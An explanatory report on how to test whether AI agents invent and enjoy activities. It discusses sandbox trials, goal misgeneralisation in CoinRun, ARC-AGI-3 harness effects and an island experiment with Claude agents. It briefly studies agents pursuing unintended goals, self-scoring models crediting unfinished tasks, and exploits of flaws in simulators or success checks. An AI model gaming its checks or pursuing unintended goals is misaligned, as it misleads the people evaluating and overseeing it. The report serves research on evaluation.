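# Testing whether AI agents invent and enjoy new activities beyond the games they were trained on

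## What is measured, and what a high game score leaves open

An artificial agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Researchers have built agents to play games since the early days of computing, partly because scores make agents easy to compare. In a smaller line of work, experimenters put an agent in a world with objects and physical rules but no score or task, and study what it does. They ask whether the agent invents activities and whether it shows any sign of enjoying them. They also have to check that an apparent invention does not come from a flaw in the simulator or the test.

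### Agents, rewards and goals

Many game-playing agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal description. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state after the agent acts. The designer adds a reward function, which assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. The agent's policy is a function that maps the current state to an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of rewards, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a constant no greater than 1. The agent receives the rewards but has no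 access to the reward function.

A training game is the scored task on which an agent learned. Game competence is the agent's success at any game whose goal someone else has set, including games new to it. If the designer deletes only the reward function, the game becomes a sandbox, a world with objects and rules but no score, goal or end state.

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation of what the agent is to bring about, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For "stack five blocks", the representation could be the number five, and the function could count the blocks in the tallest column. A self-set goal is one the agent adopts without being given it by a prompt, score or curriculum. An activity is a connected stretch of behaviour organised around something the agent is trying to do or maintain.

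The word "agent" covers two kinds of system. One is the product of reinforcement learning just described, whose skills come from a policy shaped by particular rewards. The other is built on a language model, a program that learned to predict the next piece of human-written text. Developers connect the model to a world through a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and prompts. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this with an off-the-shelf coding assistant on a simulated island. They use "agent" for the whole deployed system because the model's weights never changed.

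In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses comes from the agent or from outside. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of action by the reward it led to, but the designer defines that reward. They argue that language models can neither evaluate their own behaviour nor supply the standard, because they imitate patterns in human text and rely on external signals for evaluation. That view fits the text-prediction stage of training better than it fits current products, which also go through reinforcement learning and can often check their work with tools.

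For a tester, the more practical difference is what the system already knows. A language model has read about bowling, so if it rolls a rock at a row of blocks, it has applied an old human idea to new objects. A reinforcement learner that had only ever stacked blocks would have had no such description to draw on. Both could count as inventing an activity, which here requires a self-set goal in this world but not an idea new to humanity.

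### Four separate claims

It is easy to slide from one of the following claims to the next.

| Claim | Who supplies the goal | What shows success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wins its training game | The designer, through the reward | The training score |
| The agent wins unfamiliar games with a fixed goal | The designer of each new game | The score in each new game |
| The agent invents activities where nobody gives it a goal | The agent | Nothing, until someone states a standard |
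| The agent enjoys those activities | The agent | Depends on the meaning of "enjoy" |

Suppose a developer trains an agent to stack blocks and gives it one point for every block in the tallest column. The agent becomes very good at this. The developer then stops giving points and leaves the agent in a sandbox with blocks, a rock and a ring, the last two of which it has never encountered.

An agent that can only win its training game will most likely stack blocks even in a world with no score. Its policy still turns states into actions without a reward, and it learned to stack in states full of blocks. The rock and the ring were not part of its training, so it may bump into them, ignore them, or try to add the rock to the tower as if it were a block. A tester would be wrong to count the tower as an invention, because the agent is repeating what it learned in the training game.

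Suppose the agent can also win unfamiliar games. The tester asks it to drop the ring over the column, then to knock the column down with the rock, and it soon manages both. This ability doesn't determine what the agent does once the tester stops asking. Although it could carry out many other tasks with the rock and the ring, it may set itself none of them and instead stand still, wait for an instruction, repeat the last task or go back to stacking.

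Language models have shown this gap. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of files modelled on public services, such as the records for planning hospital wards, with up to 50 turns per run. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, the agent produced something in 86.0% of runs. Under open prompts such as "Do what you want", the agent read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or a task of its own choosing in only 18.7%. In about a third of the open runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

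The percentages are a poor guide to how often a current system would invent something, because the summary task was very easy, a folder of records offers less to play with than a physical world, and most of the ten models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. They are good evidence that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. The gap varied greatly between models. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in any open run, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90.0% of them. But a high rate of output doesn't prove invention, since about half of all Apertus-8B's open runs yielded only boilerplate files.

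Once the requests stopped in the sandbox, an agent that does invent activities might line up some blocks, roll the rock at them, and set them up again further away. Later it might prop the ring against a block and throw things through it. An observer could tell what the agent was trying to do at each stage, and no prompt or score would explain the behaviour. This is open-ended generalisation, which means producing new, coherent activities in an unfamiliar world with no set task.

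Even then, the observer would not know that the agent enjoyed the bowling. A developer can build a program that earns an internal bonus for unfamiliar outcomes, and that bonus could lead it to keep trying new arrangements of rock and blocks. Enjoyment, in the sense that a test can detect, would need further signs, such as the agent returning to bowling when other activities were available or accepting some disadvantage in order to bowl.

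An agent that never stacks more than two blocks could still invent a dozen activities, and an agent could enjoy stacking without inventing anything. Claims about skill, invention and enjoyment therefore each need separate evidence.

### Why an invented activity is hard to score

A game defines success before anyone plays it. Colas and colleagues call evaluation in reinforcement learning "often trivial" because the reward functions exist in advance, and the experimenter can keep some goals out of training and later compute a success rate on them. When an agent forms its own goals, the tester may lack both parts of a goal, its representation and the measure of progress toward it.

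Suppose the block-stacking agent leaves twelve blocks in a rough circle with the ring in the middle. If it meant to draw a clock face, it has finished, but if it meant to wall in the ring, it hasn't, because the wall has gaps. If the blocks just landed there after a series of throws, the agent wasn't trying to make a circle, so the circle can't be judged as a success or failure, though the agent may have been playing a throwing game.

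So someone has to set a standard, and each option has a problem. The agent can set it, as a language model does when it writes down a plan, but it may then also declare its own success, rightly or wrongly. The tester can list interesting behaviours beforehand, but Colas and colleagues warn that test goals chosen by an experimenter are biased towards what the experimenter thinks relevant. A fixed list has the same weakness because it misses behaviour that nobody foresaw, which is what the tester would most like to catch. Human judges can review the record afterwards. The survey accepts some subjectivity here because the aim is behaviour that people find interesting, but it also calls for more objective measures so that researchers can compare methods.

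A measure meant to go beyond task completion can easily still judge an agent by a standard it was given. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) calls for measures of the quality of behaviour in open-ended settings, beyond task completion. Its main measure is how well an agent's actions serve a persona, which is a set of value preferences assigned by the experimenters. It also counts the different types of action, which helps detect an agent stuck in a loop. A persona leaves the agent far more room than a game score does, but the experimenters still choose what the agent should care about.

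### The 2011 proposal: sample many games

An older approach keeps the score and multiplies the games. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed to test an agent on a broad sample of games it had never seen. They started from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

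Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(μ, π) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The formula has two practical defects. No procedure can compute K in general, and an agent that takes a million years to choose a move scores as well as one that chooses the same move quickly.

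Schaul and colleagues proposed replacing K with a quantity that can be computed. It is the length of a game's rules, written in a compact notation called a game description language, plus the logarithm of the time it takes to run the game. The tester would draw games at random, short descriptions more often than long ones, and average the agent's results, so the estimate would improve with every game added. Each agent would also get a fixed amount of time to divide between a learning phase, in which points do not count, and an evaluation phase, in which they do. The agent would choose when to switch and could not switch back. This would remove the advantage of playing badly at first to show improvement later.

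The scheme covers unfamiliar games thoroughly and deliberately covers nothing else. Schaul and colleagues could not conceive of a way to measure the intelligence of an agent that has no goal-driven behaviour, so they assumed that every environment gives a numeric reward. They also held that only actions can be evaluated objectively, which excludes internal processes such as awareness.

Their definition of a game also leaves out the player's feelings. They adapted it from the games scholar Jesper Juul, whose definition includes a player who exerts effort and "feels attached to the outcome". They removed the player, and the attachment with it, because a test of intelligence cannot presuppose a player. They do list fun among their reasons for using games, but they mean fun for people, which makes it easier to recruit students.

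A top score on such a test would show that an agent wins unfamiliar games. The test would produce no score in the sandbox with the rock and the ring. The same limit applies to later and much richer test beds such as DeepMind's XLand and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, because their designers decide what counts as winning.

### Open-ended learning

Research on open-ended learning aims to build agents that keep acquiring new skills without an engineer choosing each one. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, trace the idea of open-ended intelligent machines back to 1969 and find two main traditions since. One looks for environments, or programs that generate environments, that never run out of new problems. The other grew out of robotics modelled on child development and puts the source of novelty in the agent. Instead of a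 task score, it uses intrinsic reward, a training signal computed from the agent's own experience, such as novelty or learning progress. Agents that generate their own goals are called autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Sigaud and colleagues point out that an autotelic agent is not necessarily open-ended, because it may keep drawing on the same limited set of goals. For example, a block-stacker that always chooses between a tower of four and a tower of five sets its own goals but never goes beyond those two. The paper's formal definition of open-endedness depends on whether an observer keeps finding something new.

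### Two senses of "enjoy"

Machine learning borrowed the idea of intrinsic reward from psychology, where enjoyment was part of it. Sigaud and colleagues quote a 2004 paper by Andrew Barto and others that describes intrinsic motivation as being moved to act because something is "inherently enjoyable". The engineering version replaced enjoyment with a number. A program that earns one point for every surprising observation has an intrinsic reward, but the point alone is no reason to think the program enjoys surprise.

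In the behavioural sense, an agent enjoys an activity if it takes it up without outside reward, returns to it when alternatives are available, and continues even when that means giving something up, such as time for other activities. A tester can check all of this. If the agent in the sandbox bowls, the tester can add other objects, or make the blocks slower to set up, and see whether it keeps bowling.

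An agent enjoys an activity in the felt sense if doing it is a pleasant experience for the agent. Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has that experience. Two agents could conceivably bowl in the same way for the same number of hours, one with the experience and one without, and the record of their behaviour would be identical. Some philosophers doubt that two such agents could share the same internal organisation, but a tester would still have to look inside the agents to apply that view. Asking a language model does not help much either, because it learned from text in which people describe having fun and can produce such descriptions whatever its inner state. Cloos and colleagues accordingly limit their criteria for play to observable behaviour and leave open whether the machine experiences enjoyment, absorption or fun.

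A tester first tests the game-trained agent on increasingly unfamiliar games, then leaves it in a sandbox for a free period with no assigned goal, and records and counts the activities that appear. The tester then judges whether those activities amount to play and whether the agent enjoys them. Next, the tester sets held-out goals, which the agent learns of only after the free period, so it could not have prepared for them on purpose. Finally, the tester looks for exploits, which are successes that depend on a flaw in the simulator, the test software, the scoring or the agent's own check of its success.

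## Testing a game-trained agent one step at a time

A tester who puts a game-trained agent straight into a sandbox may learn little. If the agent wanders and does nothing interesting, it may have failed to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, or it may have coped well but had no goal. The tester can distinguish these cases by running five tests in sequence.

| Test | What changes | A pass shows | A fail shows |
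|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The levels of the training game | Skill that does not rest on remembered levels | Memorised levels |
| 2 | The position of the objective | Pursuit of the intended objective | A different goal, or lost skill |
| 3 | The game, with its goal stated | Skill that carries over to new rules and objects | Skill tied to the training games |
| 4 | The game, with its goal left unstated | Ability to find out what the designer counts as winning | Inability to find the goal, or a harness that loses what the agent learned |
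| 5 | No goal exists | Goals of the agent's own | Very little, if the agent has a fixed policy |

### Unseen levels of the same game

The first test keeps the rules and the objective and changes only the layout. It measures the generalisation gap, which is the agent's mean score on its training levels minus its mean score on levels it has never seen.

Suppose a block-stacking agent trained in 200 rooms with different arrangements of blocks and obstacles, and its score is the height of its tallest column. It averages 9.0 blocks in those rooms and 6.5 in 200 new rooms generated by the same program, a gap of 2.5 blocks. The tester should report both means along with the gap, because an agent that stacks two blocks in every room has no gap but hardly any skill. Comparing the agent with a random policy also helps. If random actions average 1.5 blocks, the agent beats chance by 7.5 blocks in the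 familiar rooms and 5.0 in the new ones, so it keeps two thirds of its advantage.

A large gap often means the agent memorised its levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that without enough variety in training, reinforcement learning tends to produce simple memorised action sequences that break when conditions change. Researchers built Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, to study this problem. A program generates each game's levels, so an agent can't succeed by remembering a few of them.

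The gap between training and test scores can be small even if the agent relies on a pattern specific to the level generator, because the same generator makes the new levels. If every tower in training stood next to a red wall, the agent may have learned to pile things up beside red walls, and it would score just as well in the new rooms, where the same pattern holds.

### The same game with the objective moved

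Langosco and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then put it in random places the agent could reach.

The agent still ran and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

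A success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent that runs through a level will bump into some coins by accident. Any tester who moves an objective therefore needs a baseline for comparison. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a new agent that was trained on 100,000 generated levels and then tested with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought that better avoidance of monsters, lava and dead ends could explain the difference of 3.63 points. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar base rate for a policy that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy would, so the coin may have attracted it weakly.

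The tester also has to separate a wrong goal from lost skill. An agent that dies or gets stuck has lost its skill, but one that safely reaches the wrong place is still competent. Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a rule that optimises nothing. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralising agent was pursuing a goal, against 0.0674 for one that had lost its skill. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, where a tester has to watch the agent's paths and vary the level instead.

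One such variation showed that the CoinRun agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall at the end. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere. Whether an agent passes this test therefore depends on small details of its training levels, so the tester needs to know them.

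In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, where each chest used up one key and only opening chests gave a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Someone who had not seen the training levels could easily mistake this for an activity the agent had invented, since it collected keys it did not need and got no reward for them, but the habit came from a game in which keys had been scarce.

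### New games with a stated goal

In the third test, researchers change the game itself but still tell the agent what counts as success. Scores are then harder to compare across games, because ten points may be excellent in one and poor in another.

DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D space of generated worlds and multiplayer games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its researchers ranked agents by percentiles of their normalised scores on a set of evaluation tasks. They divided each score by a reference score for the same task, so 1.0 means "as good as the reference" in every game. The percentiles show how evenly an agent performs across tasks. Suppose agent A scores 1.0 on eight tasks and 0 on two, while agent B scores 0.7 on all ten. A has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.7, but its 10th percentile is 0, while B's is 0.7. Low percentiles reveal failures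 that an average hides, which mattered because the researchers wanted agents that were competent across many tasks and did not fail badly on any.

The XLand researchers trained agents in generations, each learning from the best agent of the previous generation, and revised the metric as the agents improved. The final agents showed broad ability on held-out tasks and failed completely on only a small percentage, which were also impossible for humans. But the held-out tasks were still part of XLand, so an agent could pass them all and still do badly in a world someone else designed.

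Google DeepMind ran that harder version of the test on its later agent, SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). The team fine-tuned a Gemini language model on a mixture of gameplay and ordinary training data. The agent sees the screen as a human player does and sends keyboard and mouse commands, with no access to the game's internal state. It trained in several commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. The team then tested it in two games it had not trained on, ASKA and Minecraft, where it attempted 50 tasks from 15 starting configurations each. The team, which ran these tests on its own agent, reports robust generalisation to unseen environments and, across all the games, a much smaller gap to human players than the first SIMA agent had.

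The choice of games matters because a language model may already have read about a game it has never played. There is a lot of text about Minecraft online, so success there may depend heavily on that reading. ASKA only became available in June 2024, so the model has less text about it to draw on. However, ASKA is a Viking survival game like Valheim, and the team acknowledges that its gathering, crafting, building and combat resemble what the agent had practised elsewhere. Success in ASKA shows that the agent can handle new visuals, menus and mechanics, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can pursue unfamiliar kinds of goals.

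SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without human demonstrations. One model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt. The team reports that the agent learned new skills from this experience. However, the scoring model may give credit for a task the agent has not completed, and once the agent has practised in a game, that game no longer counts as unseen.

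### New games whose goal the agent must discover

In the fourth test, there is a goal, but the agent isn't told what it has to do to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 small turn-based games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and it has to work out what these actions do and what completes a level. The agent is told that there is a goal, because the prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

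The score measures how few actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is (h/a)², with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking time doesn't affect the score. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

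This rewards an agent for finishing a level in few moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the squared term as a quadratic penalty on exploration. An agent that spent thirty moves sliding a block back and forth to see what it could do with it would lose most of its credit for the level, although a sandbox trial is meant to detect this kind of behaviour.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this condition, and a typical person would not solve them all. For each level, the human baseline h is the upper median of the action counts among those who finished it. The baseline was stricter at launch, when The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that it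 was the second-best of the ten players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes an estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

At release, the best model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

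### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The two results come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations so earlier work remains usable.

OpenAI had explained in July why this matters, after studying GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest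 in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way at every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

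The two headline figures also come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the difference is 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 points at "high". Astra did better with its memory intact and no reasoning effort than without its memory at maximum effort. Oddly, "none" also beat "low" in the Standard harness. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize's results don't show whether this is the cause.

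The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter figure is closer to what the deployed system can do. Comparing one model's Standard figure with another's Provider Adapter figure is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

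Besides improving memory, a harness can contain part of the solution. In early tests by the Foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. Retained reasoning is acceptable by that standard, so Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that it can discover unstated goals in games of this type.

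It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond games of this type, because developers have known the format since the benchmark came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. These reports include no such result for Astra, and a tester would want one before treating its score as evidence of a general ability.

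In ARC-AGI-3, the agent only has to find a goal that the designer chose. The ARC Prize Foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities the benchmark tests, but in this report's terms that is too generous. The Foundation says that the games have closed-ended goals, and it is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation.

### A world with no goal

For the fifth test, deleting the score and watching what the agent does reveals almost nothing about many game-trained agents. The score shaped their policies during training but was never an input to them. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, so if the observations stay the same, the CoinRun agent will keep running to the right.

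Langosco and colleagues have unusually direct evidence for this. Their agent had two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest values to situations in which the agent was touching the end wall. Yet when the wall was permeable, the actor moved the agent through it and kept going, away from those situations. The actor was therefore not using the critic's reward estimates to choose its moves, nor was it using the score.

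The argument may not hold if the game displays the score on the screen, because removing the score changes what the agent sees and may change its behaviour for that trivial reason. Losing the reward function would also directly affect agents that search through possible moves as they play and compare the predicted rewards. For an ordinary fixed policy, though, the tester should first record what the agent does in its training game with the score hidden. Any behaviour that reappears in the sandbox is then more likely to be a habit than an invention.

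Even if the agent continues to learn, it needs another source of reward or a way to set goals. When the reward is always zero, no action earns more than any other, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

### Agents that generate their own goals

Colas and colleagues survey reinforcement learning agents with such a mechanism. The agent's policy takes the current observation and a goal as inputs. A goal generator picks a goal, such as a column of five blocks. The policy then acts for a while, and the agent's own success function scores the attempt, so the environment doesn't need to supply a score. The learning algorithm uses that score to improve the policy, and the generator picks another goal. It may favour goals at which the agent is currently improving, a signal known as learning progress.

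The agent can also learn from its failures. If it tried to stack five blocks and managed three, the algorithm can store the attempt as a successful example of stacking three. Once the agent has practiced enough, the developer could freeze the policy, and the agent would still pursue various goals in a sandbox as long as the generator kept supplying them.

Earlier systems of this kind represented goals as sentences or as images of a desired outcome. More recent ones use a language model to propose tasks that are new, interesting and at the limit of the agent's ability. SIMA 2's self-improvement follows this approach.

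Because a designer built the generator, the goals may be the designer's rather than the agent's. If the generator only picks from a fixed range of column heights, the designer has in effect listed every goal in advance. A language model can propose goals that the designer never thought of, but in SIMA 2 one model proposes the task and another carries it out. The goals can count as self-set if "the agent" means the whole system, but not if it means only the second model, which is following a curriculum. Either definition is defensible, but the tester has to choose one before the trial. A tester who counts the task-setting model as part of the agent must also count everything that model learned about human games in training as the agent's prior knowledge.

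A goal may still be the agent's own even if a designer built the generator that proposed it. Langosco and colleagues observe that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet people care more about things like food and love than about the number of their descendants. We usually credit a plan to build a sandcastle to the person rather than to evolution, because evolution supplied only general drives. In the same way, a designer who gives an agent a general preference for novelty has not told it to go bowling. The test is how much of the particular goal the designer specified. A tester can look for the goal in the generator's code, prompt and examples, and can also run the generator in a second world with different objects. If it proposes much the same goals there, they depend little on the world the agent is in.

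The frozen-policy argument may not apply to agents built on language models. Their weights usually stay fixed during a trial, but their input includes text they wrote earlier. An agent that writes down a plan to roll the rock at the blocks and rereads it before each action has a goal among its inputs, which the CoinRun agent never had. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 included unfinished plans like this.

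The harness therefore matters even more in a sandbox than in a game. An agent that forgets its reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 can work out the goal again from the game's winning condition. If it forgets a goal it invented in a sandbox, it has no winning condition to work from, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it never had a goal.

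## Setting up a sandbox trial with no task

To run a sandbox trial, a tester builds a world, gives the agent a way to act in it, and sets up a memory that lasts for the whole free period. The tester then has to start the agent without telling it what to do. This is hard because a language-model agent does nothing until it receives some text, and almost any text contains a hint. The island experiment by Cloos and colleagues is a good worked example because they published their prompts along with their results.

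### The world and its objects

The 110-metre island has raised platforms of different heights, including the Peak and the even taller Spire. It also has twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, which the agent can carry, stack, climb on, throw or set down at any angle. The simulator uses rigid-body physics, so towers can topple. Objects that fall into the surrounding water are lost until the next reset, but an agent that falls in reappears at its starting point. Nothing on the island earns points or ends the run.

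Cloos and colleagues also included a mechanic that they didn't tell the agents about. When the rock hits something hard enough, up to eight small cubes appear. Twelve cubes are enough for two towers of five, so an agent can build a third only if it discovers this. Any sandbox for language models should have a similar mechanic. A model's training covers a great deal about blocks and towers, but it can't have included the fact that rocks on this island produce cubes, so a model that uses the trick must have learned it in the sandbox.

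The choice of objects influences which activities an agent invents. A rock and some blocks make bowling possible, and a ring can serve as a hoop. Twelve cubes match the hours on a clock, and several agents built clocks or sundials. To see which activities still appear with different objects, a tester can repeat the trial with, for example, seven planks and a rope. Removing the objects altogether would leave the agent with nothing to play with.

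### Actions and observations

The agent has six commands: move to a position, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. It can pick up objects within 6 metres, place them within 7 metres, and throw them at up to 10 metres per second. A text file explains how to send the commands but not what to use them for.

Each observation is a structured list of everything on the island, not an image. The list gives each object's name, position, size, orientation, shape and colour. This rules out failure to recognise objects in a picture as an explanation for an idle agent. It also means the agent reads the designers' name for every object.

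Because the agent is a coding assistant with a terminal, it can write programs that send the commands. One agent wrote a script to lay out a Christmas tree from the cubes, with detours around those already placed. A tester therefore has to record the agent's programs as well as its movements. The world runs in real time while the model is thinking, so two models that spend thirty hours on the island may take very different numbers of actions.

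### Memory, resets and cost

In the main experiment, Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen separate agents for thirty hours each, all using Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Each agent had a folder with one memory file for events and another for knowledge and techniques. Five minutes before the end of each hour, the harness reminded the agent to update its notes. At the end of the hour, it cleared the conversation and restored the island to its original state but kept the folder. The next session began with the full knowledge file and a one-line summary of every recorded event.

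Coding assistants normally handle long conversations by summarising them, but after a few hours of this the agents became less active and often got stuck in loops of doing nothing. The researchers therefore introduced the hourly resets, which helped. Each run is better described as 30 one-hour sessions connected by notes than as 30 hours of continuous activity, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can keep itself occupied for a day.

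The resets may also have encouraged variety. Every hour, the agent started with a tidy island and a list of what it had already done, which made it a natural time to choose something new. For 25 sessions in a row, one agent began by reviewing its list and picking a figure it hadn't yet drawn. But the resets also destroyed whatever the agent had built, so no construction could take longer than an hour. A tester could separate these effects by clearing the conversation but not the world.

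Cloos and colleagues estimate that all their reported runs cost about $8,000 in model fees. The runs total roughly 1,300 agent-hours, including the comparison groups and the later skill tests, so the average was about $6 an hour. The hourly price would differ a lot between models.

### Text that may supply the activity

Cloos wanted as few constraints as possible, to see what the agents do when nobody tells them what to do, according to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026). The first message in each session was just "Begin". He and his colleagues write in their paper that they did not prompt the agent to generate tasks, create, experiment or play, but in the caption to their first figure they write that they "ask it to be curious and to explore". Both descriptions are fair, because that request was in the text the agent received besides "Begin".

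The system prompt told the agent to embody a persona file named SOUL.md, which describes the agent as naturally curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning. An agent playing this character has a reason to switch activities, and the tester would then count the switch as variety. The file also permits the agent to swear and gives "holy shit" as an example. Agents wrote "holy shit" when something worked, but because the file had suggested the phrase, it is poor evidence of excitement.

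Building curiosity into the agents is fine as long as the tester doesn't then report it as a discovery. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025), for example, proposes societies of agents that have no external rewards and openly makes curiosity their driving force. In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos said the results show that it is possible to design an agent that is curious and sets its own goals, which is a more modest claim than saying that curiosity appeared by itself.

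Another possible source is the automatic reply. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This lets the agent choose any activity but discourages it from doing nothing. An agent that would have been content to sit on the beach had to turn down the same request repeatedly. Some agents did turn it down, by replying with a single full stop and taking no action, so the message didn't force them to be active. Even so, a neutral message, such as the current time, would be better because it would give the agent another turn without urging it to act.

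The memory files also came with instructions. Those for the knowledge file ask the agent to record techniques and suggest that it label claims as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the agent should note what would confirm or refute it, then promote or delete it. This comes close to asking for experiments. Infobae quotes Antonio Norelli, who led the project's conceptual work, as saying that the agents have a rather scientific attitude. That may well be true, but the instructions also called for such an attitude.

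Finally, the names of the objects can hint at what to do. The route up to the Spire includes platforms named SteppingStone, TowerBase and Summit. An agent could work out from the coordinates which platforms are high, but the names also imply that someone expects it to climb them. Another name reveals part of the hidden mechanic, because the cubes produced by the rock appear in the observations as "ImpactBlock". In one of the later skill tests, an agent with no experience of the island noticed a new object called ImpactBlock_13, then threw the rock hard to find out whether impacts create blocks. The new cubes could easily have been called "Block_13" and the platforms "Object_4".

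### Five runs without the persona

Cloos and colleagues tested one of these influences by running five more Claude Code agents without the persona file, adding little more to the system prompt than the folder's location and the world's address. After thirty hours, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents had recorded.

This is useful evidence against the simplest objection, that the agents kept themselves busy only because a file described them as curious. But the experimenters kept everything else the same, including the automatic reply, the memory files with their headings, the object names and the hourly resets. The agents also still had Claude Code's default instructions and whatever habits Opus 4.7 had acquired in training. The activities could have come from any of these.

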